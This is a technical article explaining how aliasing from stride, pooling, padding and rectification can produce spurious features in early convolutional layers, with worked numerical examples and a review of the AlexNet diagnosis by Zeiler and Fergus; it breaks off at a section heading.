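# Aliasing and texture artefacts as sources of spurious features in early convolutional layers

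## What do the first layers contain, and what would make a feature there spurious?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that passes small grids of numbers over a picture and computes new grids from the result. It works in layers, and the first few are closest to the raw picture. Researchers usually describe those layers as banks of feature detectors, which respond to such things as vertical edges, changes from blue to yellow, or fur. A feature is spurious when such a description is wrong. The apparent detector's pattern may come from aliasing (the false coarse patterns that appear when a grid samples fine detail too sparsely), the software that draws the detector, incomplete training, someone's labelling scheme, or flaws in the photographs. The mistake matters to interpretability researchers, who try to explain a trained network by its internal parts,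 because their accounts of the later layers build on accounts of the early ones.

### Pixels, filters and feature maps

A digital camera samples brightness at evenly spaced points on a grid and stores each sample as a pixel, with one number per pixel for a greyscale image or three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. The spacing limits the detail an image can record, because a pattern with a frequency above half the sampling rate, called the Nyquist frequency, produces the same samples as a coarser pattern.

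Take a grey picture, eight pixels wide and eight high, in which every row reads 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90. It shows a dark strip on the left, a bright field on the right and one vertical edge between them. Now take a filter, a three-by-three grid of weights whose rows all read −1, 0, +1. The network lays the filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. Inside the dark strip the sum is 3 × (10 − 10) = 0. Across the edge it is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. As the filter slides along a row one pixel at a time it fits in six places and gives 0, 240, 240, 0, 0, 0. This sliding sum is a convolution. The full six-by-six grid of responses is a feature map, and the filter, applied at every position, is one unit of the layer. (Many writers say "channel" or "neuron" instead.)

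Most networks then apply a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces every negative number with zero. If the picture is mirrored, so that the bright field is on the left, the same filter gives −240 at the edge, which the ReLU turns into 0. So this unit detects only edges that go from dark to bright, from left to right.

The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one output and the next. With a stride of two, the network computes only every second response, and the row above becomes 0, 240, 0. Pooling thins the map by summarising small windows of responses. If the network keeps the larger of each pair of neighbours, the same row becomes 240, 240, 0. Padding is a rim of extra pixels, usually zeros, that lets the filter be centred on pixels at the picture's border. The receptive field of a unit is the part of the original picture that can affect one of its responses. For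 the first-layer unit here, it is three pixels by three. A second-layer unit with its own three-by-three filter has a receptive field of five by five, or seven by seven if the first layer has a stride of two.

Filters in real networks are larger and take colour input. AlexNet, the 2012 network whose first layer *GaborNet* (2019) reproduces, has 96 first-layer filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or 363 numbers each, for pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps that each reduce the network's error a little. Some modern convolutional networks still use large strides. ConvNeXt V2, whose filters *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines, begins with a 96-unit layer of stride four, which computes outputs at one position in sixteen.

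### What researchers find in first layers

Two kinds of filter dominate the first layers of networks that learn from photographs. A Gabor filter is a patch of stripes that fades towards its rim. Its formula multiplies a wave by a bell curve:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(ωx′ + ψ), where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

The angle θ sets the direction of the stripes, ω how closely spaced they are, ψ where they start and σ the size of the patch. The filter with rows of −1, 0, +1 is a very crude version of this pattern, with one dark stripe and one bright one. A colour-contrast filter has one colour on one side and roughly the complementary colour on the other.

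*On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) reports that Gabor-like filters appear "in a wide range of settings". Recent inventories still find colour-contrast filters as well. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the 64 first-layer filters of ResNet-34, a common image classifier, and includes a class for filters that change smoothly between two near-complementary colours.

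*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports exceptions. It compares networks under four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and finds colour-opponent patches in their first layers but no oriented Gabor patterns. A score for how strongly one frequency dominates a filter was 1.99 ± 0.52 under standard training and 1.73 ± 0.45 for random, untrained weights, a difference well within the spread. The untrained filters also showed colour-opponent patches, so the patches alone are little evidence of learning.

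### A hand-made catalogue of 1,056 units

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying such a network unit by unit, as biologists study cells. Later that year, the group published a detailed survey of InceptionV1's first five layers, sorting 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 units into families by hand.

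The survey starts with Gabor and colour-contrast filters, which made up most of the first layer in every vision model the team had looked at, though InceptionV1's are messier than most. Gabor filters nearly always came in pairs with opposite signs. The numerical example shows why this might be useful. One filter responds to a dark-to-bright edge, and its negative responds to the bright-to-dark edge that the ReLU would otherwise delete. Units in the second layer combine such pairs and respond to an edge whichever side is dark. About a quarter of the units in the third layer respond most to single lines. The fourth layer has curves, small circles and triangles, and the fifth, which still counts as early, has boundary detectors and crude head detectors.

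For each unit, the team used four main kinds of evidence: feature visualisations (images optimised to make the unit respond as strongly as possible), photographs that strongly activate the unit, the weights that connect it to the previous layer, and the weights that connect it to the next layer. Readers could open any unit and see its 50 strongest connections on either side, which helped guard against hand-picked examples. The team wrote whole articles about some units but spent a few minutes on many others.

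The team suspected that some of the families are "real", but described many others as "categories of convenience" or as categories in which it had little confidence. It treated a feature visualisation as something like a variable name in a program, a convenient stand-in for a number but not a full description of what the unit does. Many fifth-layer units were hard to describe briefly. The team left open whether the families reflect natural clusters or a somewhat arbitrary taxonomy that is useful to people.

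That last doubt applies to the curve detectors, one of the best-studied families, each of which prefers a curve at its own angle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes these units as a "fractured view" of one continuous structure. Its method lets a single feature occupy several dimensions of a layer's activity, and one such feature stayed active through all orientations and encoded the angle as a position on a circle. On this account, the network still represents curves, but their division into separate detectors looks more like a consequence of reading the network one unit at a time.

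### Three claims behind the word "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activity, and nodes in a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, identify a further slide, between an internal part of the network (the vehicle) and the property of the input that this part stands for, such as a curve (the content). For early layers it helps to break the word into three claims:

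- The response claim: the unit responds reliably to a stated pattern.
- The origin claim: training put that response there.
- The scene claim: later layers use the response to represent something in the scene, that is, something in front of the camera.

The response claim is the easiest to establish. Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, call it pretty easy to show that when a curve detector fires strongly, its input contains a curve. They expect more dispute over whether the curve itself causes the response, whether the unit responds to many kinds of curve, and whether it has a second function. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of their units show clocks, and a hasty reader might label it a clock detector. For a single first-layer filter, the response claim is almost trivial. Among all patches with the same total energy (the sum of the squared pixel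 values), the one proportional to the filter's own weights produces the largest response. Even a filter of random numbers therefore has a pattern to which it reliably responds most strongly.

The natural way to test the origin claim is to compare the trained weights with the weights before training. Chowers and Weiss (2022) did this for whole first layers in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* They broke small image patches into principal components, which for photographs correspond roughly to patterns ranging from coarse to fine, and measured how strongly the filters respond to each. For component uᵢ and K filters wₖ, the measure is eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)², and the list of eᵢ is the layer's energy profile. On CIFAR-10, profiles from different random starts correlated at 0.99 after training, while trained and starting profiles correlated at −0.13 ± 0.18, so the profile came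 from training.

It did so, however, even when the labels were nonsense. Chowers and Weiss trained the same kind of network on randomly assigned labels and got nearly the same profile, with correlations to the properly trained version of 0.90 to 0.96 on three datasets. Their explanation comes from a simplified two-layer network without ReLU, in which the profile after t training steps is, up to a constant and a small random term,

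eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ,

where η is the step size and λᵢ measures how much of component i the training patches contain. The labels do not appear in the formula at all. Early in training the filters favour whatever is strongest in the patches; with more steps they even out the differences between components. The formula's correlation with the profiles of real networks was about 0.9 or higher. A related result for networks that learn without labels appears in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026): with one simple nonlinearity the first-layer weights converged to plain waves, as the theory predicted, and on colour pictures each wave was sensitive to a single channel, either grey or one of two colour-opponent ones. Stripes and colour contrasts can thus come from the statistics of photographs and the training procedure, and the fact that many networks share them is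 weak evidence that they serve the recognition of objects.

The scene claim requires a feature to do more than carry information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between internal states that carry information about the world, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system actually uses. They note that a classic edge-detecting brain cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture. If carrying information is enough, it represents all three. Some current definitions add a causal condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, so a state that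 could never be wrong about a property does not represent it. None of these conditions concerns where the response came from, so the origin claim must be stated separately.

### Five ways to be wrong

| Source | What it is | Claim it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling artefact | A pattern that stride, pooling or padding creates inside the network | Origin |
| Visualisation artefact | A pattern that the display tool creates, absent from what the unit computes on real images | Response, and the other two with it |
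| Training residue | Weights left noisy or half-formed because training did not shape them | Origin |
| Labelling artefact | A category that comes from the labelling scheme and not from the unit | Response, under that label |
| Image artefact | A regularity that the camera, compression or resizing put into the training images | Scene |

Padding produces the simplest sampling artefact. If the eight-by-eight picture is surrounded by a rim of zeros, the edge filter gives a response of 30 down most of the left border, where the picture has no edge. The response is perfectly regular, so the response claim may well hold, but the response comes from the zeros rather than from training. The stride can also produce a regular artefact, through aliasing. With a stride of four, the edge unit turns vertical stripes two pixels wide into a uniform map, all 240s or all 0s depending on where the stripes begin.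 Later layers may learn to rely on such patterns, in which case the reliance comes from training even though the patterns don't.

A visualisation artefact most seriously undermines the claim that a unit detects a feature, because if the unit doesn't respond to the pattern, training can't have created that response and later layers can't use it. Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, since everything in the optimised image is there because it made the unit fire more. This is true only if the visualisation method adds nothing of its own. Even if it does add something, the unit may still detect a real feature that the image hides.

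Training residue still responds to some pattern, because any fixed set of weights responds to one pattern most strongly. With a labelling artefact, the response can be real, learned and useful, even though the label is wrong. When the InceptionV1 team compared its families with the output of an automatic labelling method, it found a unit whose best match was "cat" but which seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. It is false that this unit responds to cats, but it may respond to left-pointing whiskers, and that response may be learned and useful.

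An image artefact is harder to catch because it may fail only the scene test. It can pass the response and origin tests because the pattern is present in the images and the network did learn it.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a unit responds to the edges of JPEG blocks and to little else. JPEG compresses each eight-by-eight-pixel square of a picture separately, and under heavy compression neighbouring squares no longer match where they meet, which leaves a faint lattice of straight edges. The response claim holds for this unit. The origin claim also holds if a network trained on uncompressed copies of the same pictures lacks such a unit. The scene claim fails because nothing in front of the camera had those edges.

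A feature that responds to the compression lattice is still spurious even if later layers use it. If most of the training pictures of one kind of bird came from a website that compresses heavily, later layers could use the lattice to recognise the bird, and accuracy on pictures from that website would go up. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with apples. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a brain response to redness will look like a response to ripeness, and separating the two requires apples that can be both green and ripe. The equivalent test here is to compress the same scene at several strengths, and then to show different scenes at one strength. If the response changes with the compression while the scene stays fixed, it is a response to how the file was compressed.

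An ordinary edge unit also responds to the lattice, but that does not make the unit an image artefact. If later layers use it to find the boundaries of objects, its response to a block edge is a misrepresentation, an error that only a unit with a function can make. Whether a feature counts as spurious also depends on the task. In a network built to detect doctored photographs, the unit should respond to block edges. Its response is useful there, even though it carries no information about the scene.

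The noisy filter is the reverse case. This first-layer filter looks like static, but setting its output to zero lowers the network's accuracy. That shows that later layers use the output, but not that the filter is a feature. Chowers and Weiss also trained networks whose first-layer filters stayed frozen at their random starting values. The deeper ones performed about as well as networks with trained first layers, because the later layers adjusted to the random filters. Deleting a filter from such a network would very probably lower accuracy, although training had shaped none of the filters. So a noisy filter can be training residue and still be in use. Setting its output to zero therefore settles only half of the scene claim. The output matters, but what it represents, if anything, is still unknown.

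Looking like static doesn't prove that a filter is left over from random initialization. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), some first-layer filters had complicated shapes after training that were neither Gabor stripes nor simple blobs. Whether a filter is left over depends on how far its weights moved from their starting values, and on whether they move to something similar when training restarts from a different random point. Measuring accuracy after deleting the filter doesn't test either of these. A fairer way to test whether the network needs the filter is to remove it and then retrain the later layers, since they may recover what they lost.

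## How does subsampling turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one?

Even a well-trained filter can produce a false pattern if its layer computes responses at too few positions. At a stride of four, fine stripes can complete slightly more than a whole cycle between neighbouring outputs. The outputs then show stripes that are farther apart than the real ones.

### The sampling theorem

Any row of pixels or responses is a sum of waves of different frequencies. By the sampling theorem, the samples determine the signal completely if all those frequencies are below half the sampling rate. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, point out that a signal sampled more coarsely than this may still be recoverable if it is sparse, for example if it contains only a few waves.

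Suppose an image has vertical stripes whose brightness follows cos(2π · 0.30n), where n is the pixel column. The stripes have a frequency of 0.30 cycles per pixel, so they are about 3.3 pixels apart. At a stride of one, a filter that responds to them produces a feature map with the same frequency, because a convolution can change a wave's height and position but not its frequency. At a stride of four, the layer takes 0.25 samples per pixel, so the Nyquist frequency is 0.125 cycles per pixel, well below the frequency of the stripes.

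With a stride of 4, a grating at 0.30 cycles per pixel advances by 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 cycles between one output and the next. A full cycle brings the wave back to the same value, so only the remaining 0.2 of a cycle shows up in the outputs. A grating at 0.05 cycles per pixel, with stripes 20 pixels apart, also advances by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 cycles. At equal strength, both gratings give the repeating outputs 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, so nothing in this feature map distinguishes them. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025) state in *Aliasing in Convnets* that pure frequencies have identical samples if they differ by a multiple of the sampling rate. Here the difference is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, which is the sampling rate at one output every 4 pixels.

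The false stripes also move at the wrong speed. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, the fine and false gratings both move through 0.30 of a cycle, but the false grating's cycle is 20 pixels long, so its stripes move six pixels. This mismatch makes gratings useful for detecting aliasing. At a stride of two, the sampling rate is 0.5 and the same grating appears at 0.20 cycles per pixel, because 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. The minus sign means that the false stripes move backwards, 1.5 pixels to the left for each pixel the picture moves to the right.

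| Grating (cycles per pixel) | Stripe spacing | Appears at stride 2 as | Appears at stride 4 as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 10 pixels | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 5 pixels | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 4 pixels | 0.25 (at the limit) | 0 (uniform map) |
| 0.30 | 3.3 pixels | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 2.2 pixels | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The grating at 0.25 is the earlier case of stripes two pixels wide. Near that frequency, a small change in the spacing of the fine stripes causes a large change in the spacing of the false ones. If the fine stripes move from 3.33 to 3.23 pixels apart, a change of 3 per cent, the false ones go from 20 pixels apart to about 17.

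### The folding formula

A feature map usually contains many frequencies at once. Let x be a map with m rows and n columns, and let X be its discrete Fourier transform, a table of m × n complex numbers that give the strength and position of every wave in the map. Subsampling by r keeps x′[k, l] = x[rk, rl]. Ribeiro and Schön cut the table X into r × r equal blocks, written X⁽ⁱʲ⁾, and the transform of the smaller map is their average:

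X′ = (1/r²) Σᵢ Σⱼ X⁽ⁱʲ⁾, with i and j running from 1 to r.

Every frequency of the result is thus the mean of r² frequencies of the original. To see why, take a single row and set the discarded samples to zero instead of removing them. This multiplies the row by a comb that is 1 at every r-th position and 0 elsewhere. The comb is itself an average of r waves:

(1/r) Σₐ exp(2πian/r), with a running from 0 to r − 1.

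Subsampling by a factor of r keeps the values that remain after multiplying the signal by a comb, which is 1 at multiples of r and 0 elsewhere. The comb is the average of r waves that all equal 1 at multiples of r and cancel elsewhere. Multiplying a signal by a wave shifts all its frequencies by the wave's frequency, so multiplying by the comb produces the average of r shifted copies of the spectrum. Doing the same along the columns gives r² copies.

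In a row of 40 pixels, entry k of the transform stands for k/40 cycles per pixel, so the 0.30 grating is at entry 12. A stride of four splits the transform into four blocks of ten entries and averages them, so entry 2 of the result is the mean of entries 2, 12, 22 and 32. The last two stand for 0.55 and 0.80 cycles per pixel, which on a pixel grid are the same as 0.45 and 0.20 running in the opposite direction. Gratings at 0.05, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45 therefore all end up at 0.05, as in the table. The averaging doesn't make the false stripes fainter, because in a row with a quarter as many samples, a wave of the same height has an entry a quarter as large.

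The usual remedy is to apply a low-pass filter, which keeps coarse patterns and removes fine ones, before subsampling. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) uses the same formula and states that, to subsample without distortion, the spectrum must be close to zero outside the band from −π/r to π/r radians per pixel in each direction. For a stride of four, this band covers frequencies below 0.125 cycles per pixel.

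Ribeiro and Schön call an entry "aliased" if a single high frequency contributes significantly to it, and "aliased-tangled" if several frequencies do. The 0.30 grating by itself gives an aliased entry. If the picture also contains broad stripes at 0.05 and the filter lets both patterns through, the entry is aliased-tangled, and that map does not show how much each pattern contributed.

### Why a Gabor filter does not prevent aliasing

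Since a convolution comes before the subsampling, one might expect the filter to do the cleaning. Whether it does depends on which frequencies it lets through. *Walrus* (2025), on a model of continuous physical systems, writes a strided convolution along one row, up to a constant, as

Y[k] = W[k]X[k] + Σⱼ W[k + jM] X[k + jM], with j running from 1 to r − 1.

X, W and Y are the transforms of the input, the filter and the output, M is the length of the output, and r is the stride. The filter weights each frequency before the frequencies fold together. A low-pass filter has weights near zero throughout the sum, so only the first term is left. A Gabor filter is a band-pass filter, which lets through frequencies near that of its own stripes. If its band is centred on 0.30, it removes the genuine 0.05 wave in the first term and lets the 0.30 wave through in the sum. When the whole band lies above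 the Nyquist frequency, the whole output is aliased.

This is common in first layers with large strides. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of four, which sets the limit at 0.125 cycles per pixel. A filter with two full cycles of stripes across its 11 pixels has a frequency of about 0.18, which is above that limit. The filters that look most like stripe detectors therefore produce maps with the wrong spacing.

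### Why the information may survive

Suppose one unit's filter passes only frequencies near 0.05 cycles per pixel and another's passes only frequencies near 0.30. After subsampling, each can produce a map with stripes 20 pixels apart. In the second map, those stripes can only come from the fine grating, because the filter has removed every other frequency that would produce them. The next layer has separate weights for each map, so training can make it respond differently to the same stripes depending on which unit produced them.

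This works fully only if no two frequencies in the filter's band fold onto the same frequency. With a stride of four, the band from 0.25 to 0.375 lands on the range from 0 to 0.125 without overlap. A band from 0.20 to 0.30 overlaps itself, so gratings at 0.22 and 0.28 both appear at 0.03.

Ribeiro and Schön trained networks to classify 32 × 32 wave patterns into 400 classes, one for each combination of 20 horizontal and 20 vertical frequencies. Their residual networks (convolutional networks with connections that skip over layers) subsampled twice, yet classified the patterns better than fully connected networks that did no subsampling. When they added noise, more units per layer helped, but more layers did not and could lower accuracy. One 20-layer network reached 99.2 per cent accuracy although more than half the frequency components in its subsampled maps were aliased. Ribeiro and Schön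 suggest that redundancy among the units lets later layers recover the frequency. The benefit of extra units fits that explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the mechanism.

A person can still misread the maps even where the network makes no error. For example, a second-layer unit might have weights that match stripes five outputs apart in the map of the 0.30 filter. The unit responds to a fine texture, but it looks like a detector of broad stripes 20 pixels apart in the picture. Labelling it correctly requires tracing its weights back through the first-layer filter and accounting for the stride.

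### Rectification adds its own aliases

A picture can contain nothing above the Nyquist frequency and still produce aliasing, because the ReLU creates new frequencies. A rectified wave is a sum of a constant, the original wave and waves at even multiples of its frequency, its harmonics:

max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − (2/15π) cos 4θ + …

A grating at 0.10 cycles per pixel is within the limit of 0.125 for a stride of four, but the first new harmonic that the ReLU adds, at 0.20, exceeds the limit and appears at 0.05 after subsampling. This also happens when the ReLU comes after the strided convolution. The ReLU acts on each position separately, so rectifying the strided outputs gives the same numbers as rectifying the full map and then subsampling it.

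Before rectification, the outputs for this grating repeat as 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81. Rectification changes the pattern to 1, 0, 0.31, 0.31, 0, which adds a wave with a spacing of five outputs, or 20 pixels, that was absent before. This wave has a height of 0.20, compared with 0.48 for the true grating. The false stripes are therefore about two-fifths as strong as the real ones, even though the map's input satisfied the sampling theorem.

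*Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) shows the same effect with a sine wave at frequency 40 and a sampling rate of 100. The harmonic at 80 exceeds the limit of 50 and aliases. The paper concludes that a wave's frequency must stay below a quarter of the sampling rate to keep rectification from adding false lower frequencies. With a stride of four, stripes must therefore be more than 16 pixels apart. This rule prevents aliasing of only the first new harmonic. According to *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), the ReLU can create arbitrarily high frequencies, so some aliasing remains however fine the grid. The paper replaces the ReLU with polynomials, which can raise the highest frequency only by a fixed factor.

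*Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) describes a measure that needs less computation: move the signal to a finer grid, rectify it there, remove the high frequencies and return to the original grid. *UNet-AF* (Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella, 2026) tested how much this contributes in a network for restoring blurred pictures, measuring how exactly the output moved with the input in decibels (higher is better). The network scored 79 with a filtered ReLU and 45 with a plain one, although every other layer was still protected against aliasing. The drop is an increase of roughly two thousand times in squared error, which confirms that rectification is by itself a substantial source of aliasing.

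The next layer's filters can remove some of the harmonics if they act before any further subsampling. *DC is all you need* (2024) compares two small ReLU networks on a sum of four waves. The network with filters that average neighbouring samples kept its output within a limited frequency band, while the one with filters that take differences left oscillations across the whole frequency range. Edge filters, such as the one with rows of −1, 0, +1, also take differences.

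### Max pooling as an approximate modulus

Max pooling also subsamples, and Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) give an example of the harm it can do in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*. Pooling in pairs turns the repeating series 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the series shifts by one position, every pair contains a 1, so the output is 1 throughout. However, in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) argue that max pooling can reduce aliasing when it follows a Gabor-like filter.

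Their argument compares pooling with a more stable operation. A Gabor filter's response to a grating is a wave, A cos φ, where A is the strength of the response and the phase φ depends on position. Now add a companion filter with its stripes a quarter of a cycle further along, so that its response is A sin φ. The two form a single complex filter, whose modulus is

√((A cos φ)² + (A sin φ)²) = A.

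Taking the modulus removes the phase, leaving a measure of how strongly the stripes are present but not where they start. This measure varies slowly over the picture, so subsampling distorts it little.

Ordinary networks do not compute this modulus, but a max-pooling window contains several neighbouring outputs, which can be at different phases of the wave. If one of them is near a peak, the maximum is close to A. With the 0.30 grating and a stride of four, neighbours in a row are 0.2 of a cycle (72 degrees) apart, while neighbours in a column have the same phase because the stripes are vertical. A 3 × 3 window therefore covers only three phases, and its maximum varies between A and −0.31A. Adding a vertical frequency of 0.10 tilts the stripes by about 18 degrees and spreads the nine outputs over five evenly spaced phases, so the maximum never falls below 0.81A. For vertical stripes at 0.25,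 all nine outputs are equal, so pooling has no effect.

Leterme and colleagues derive a formula for the expected error. If ωᵢ are the gaps between successive phases around the circle, and the grating is equally likely to start at any phase, the mean squared difference between the maximum and the modulus, relative to the squared modulus, is

γ² = 3/2 + (1/4π) Σᵢ (sin ωᵢ − 8 sin(ωᵢ/2)).

This comes to 1.5 for the stripes at 0.25, 0.25 for the vertical grating at 0.30, and 0.007 for the tilted one. A small change in the angle of the stripes can therefore determine whether pooling suppresses aliasing.

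The guarantee of stability under shifts has several conditions:

- The filter must respond to a band no wider than π/m radians per pixel, where m is the stride of the convolution. For AlexNet that is 0.125 cycles per pixel. Its central frequency must also be much higher than the width of the band, which excludes low-frequency filters.
- The shift must be small. At the widest permitted band, the limit along one axis is four pixels for AlexNet and two for ResNet, whose first stride is two.
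- The pooling window must be large enough to include a peak, but small compared with the distance over which the strength of the stripes changes.
- The filter's frequency and direction must avoid the bad cases, such as vertical stripes at 0.25.
- The weights for red, green and blue must have the same pattern, up to a constant factor.

Part of the error bound also rests on a conjecture that Leterme and colleagues did not prove. Real filters meet the first condition only roughly. In a version of AlexNet with 64 first-layer filters, 26 counted as Gabor-like, with an average of 67 per cent of their energy in the permitted band. The figures for ResNet-34 were 22 of 64 filters and 76 per cent. The guarantee is also loose, since even for the exact modulus, with AlexNet's widest permitted band, it allows a change of up to 39 per cent when the picture moves by one pixel.

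Leterme and colleagues tested a fixed bank of wavelet filters, which resemble Gabor filters, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Max pooling differed most from the modulus at the frequencies where the theory predicted problems, and its output was also less stable there when the photographs shifted by one pixel. The modulus was nearly stable at all frequencies. These results support the account of when max pooling works, but they do not establish how well it works with trained filters. In a companion paper, *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022), the group replaced first-layer max pooling in networks with the modulus, as an alternative to blurring away fine detail.

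Scanvic and colleagues found no such benefit from max pooling in their restoration network. Switching from filtered subsampling back to max pooling lowered the stability score from 82 to 46, and average pooling scored 47. They tested pooling at several depths, using shifts of fractions of a pixel, so their finding does not contradict a result about Gabor-like filters in the first layer, but it suggests that the result should not be extended to max pooling in general.

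### Aliasing across a whole layer

All of this follows one map at a time, but the next layer receives every map together. Haider and colleagues analyse the strided layer as a whole, using frame theory, the mathematics of representing a signal by more numbers than it strictly needs. A layer is a frame if there are constants A and B, with 0 < A ≤ B, such that

A‖x‖² ≤ Σⱼ ‖yⱼ‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

for every input x, where yⱼ is the output of filter j and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. If A is above zero, no two inputs give the same set of outputs, and one can in principle reconstruct the input exactly.

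Whether that holds depends on the layer's aliasing terms. In the notation used above,

Gₙ[k] = (1/r) Σⱼ Wⱼ[k] · Wⱼ*[k − nM],

where the star marks a complex conjugate. G₀ measures the layer's total response to each frequency. The other terms measure how far the filters, taken together, mix that frequency with the ones that share its samples. A layer is certain to be a frame if, at every frequency, G₀ is larger than the sum of the sizes of the other terms.

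The sum over j lets contributions from different filters cancel. Suppose one filter passes both the 0.05 and the 0.30 grating, which contribute p and q to the same entry of its map. A second filter also passes both but reverses the sign of the 0.30 grating, so the entry is p + q in the first map and p − q in the second. Each entry mixes the two gratings, but adding the entries gives 2p and subtracting them gives 2q. In the aliasing term, the two filters' products cancel. The term is also zero if no filter responds to both gratings, as with the narrow Gabor filters. "Aliasing" therefore means something different here than it does for a single map. A bank of ideal band-pass filters has aliasing terms of zero, even though most of its maps show their patterns at false frequencies.

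The layer also needs enough filters to preserve the information in the picture. A stride of four in both directions leaves one output position for every 16 pixels, which contain 48 numbers in a colour picture. AlexNet's first convolution has 96 filters and so produces 96 numbers at each position. That is enough to preserve everything, although the count alone does not prove that it does.

Haider and colleagues also calculated how much aliasing to expect before training. If the filter's width is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms of random filters average zero. For a filter 11 samples wide and a stride of four, their formula gives an average one-eleventh the size of the main term. With suitable scaling, the variance lies between 1/K and 2/K for K filters: between 0.125 and 0.25 for eight filters, but only about 0.004 to 0.008 for 256. A random layer with many filters therefore loses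 little to aliasing, which fits the earlier results with frozen random first layers. A layer's ability to preserve fine detail is thus poor evidence that training shaped its filters.

The analysis covers only filters along one dimension and the linear part of a layer, so it doesn't account for what the ReLU discards. Haider and colleagues showed that training can reduce the aliasing terms almost to zero in small layers, but left tests in larger networks to later work.

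## Which patterns in early feature maps have been traced to stride and padding?

The best-known diagnosis of aliasing in a trained network is for AlexNet, whose first layer has a stride of four. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, visualized what activated its second-layer units, found aliasing artefacts and attributed them to the stride. Redesigning the first two layers improved both the visualizations and the network's accuracy. The effects of padding are easier to isolate, because a blank image should otherwise produce a uniform feature map.

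### Projecting a response back to pixels

A first-layer filter has the same format as a patch of the picture, so anyone can display its weights directly. A second-layer filter has weights on the first layer's maps, which have no colours or pixels of their own. Zeiler and Fergus therefore ran the network backwards with a "deconvnet", a copy of the network that reverses each operation and learns nothing itself. After a photograph has passed through the network, the method works as follows:

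1. Choose one response in a layer and set all the others in that layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling. The forward pass recorded which position in each window held the maximum, so each value returns to that position and the rest of the window stays at zero.
3. Apply a ReLU, so that the reconstructed map has no negative values, like the original.
4. Apply the network's own filters in reverse. Each value in a map adds a copy of its filter, scaled by that value, to the layer below. At a stride of four, neighbouring copies start four pixels apart.
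5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each lower layer until the result is a grid of pixels.

Each projection looks like a fragment of the photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the response stand out. For each unit, Zeiler and Fergus displayed the projections of its nine strongest responses to the ImageNet validation photographs. They checked the method by sliding a grey square over photographs, and the response fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection. They ran this check on the fifth layer, so it does not validate the fine texture in the second-layer projections.

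### The AlexNet diagnosis

Visualisations of AlexNet showed that its first-layer filters had mostly very high or very low frequencies, and that the second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts. Zeiler and Fergus addressed these problems by using smaller filters and a smaller stride.

| | AlexNet (their replication) | Revised network |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | 11 × 11 | 7 × 7 |
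| First-layer stride | 4 | 2 |
| Second-layer stride | 1 | 2 |
| Top-1 validation error | 40.5% | 38.4% |
| Top-5 validation error | 18.1% | 16.5% |

Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which none of its five best guesses is right. The revised first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the second-layer projections were cleaner, with no visible aliasing. Zeiler and Fergus judged these differences by eye and gave no count of dead filters. The error rates are firmer evidence, because their copy of AlexNet came within 0.1 points of the published result. The gain was also large for a change to the early layers. Greatly widening three later layers lowered the top-1 error by only a further 0.9 points.

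The diagnosis is plausible because halving the stride from four to two doubles the Nyquist frequency to 0.25 cycles per pixel. Many striped filters that would alias at a stride of four don't alias at a stride of two. But the comparison doesn't isolate aliasing as the cause.

### Other explanations for the improvement

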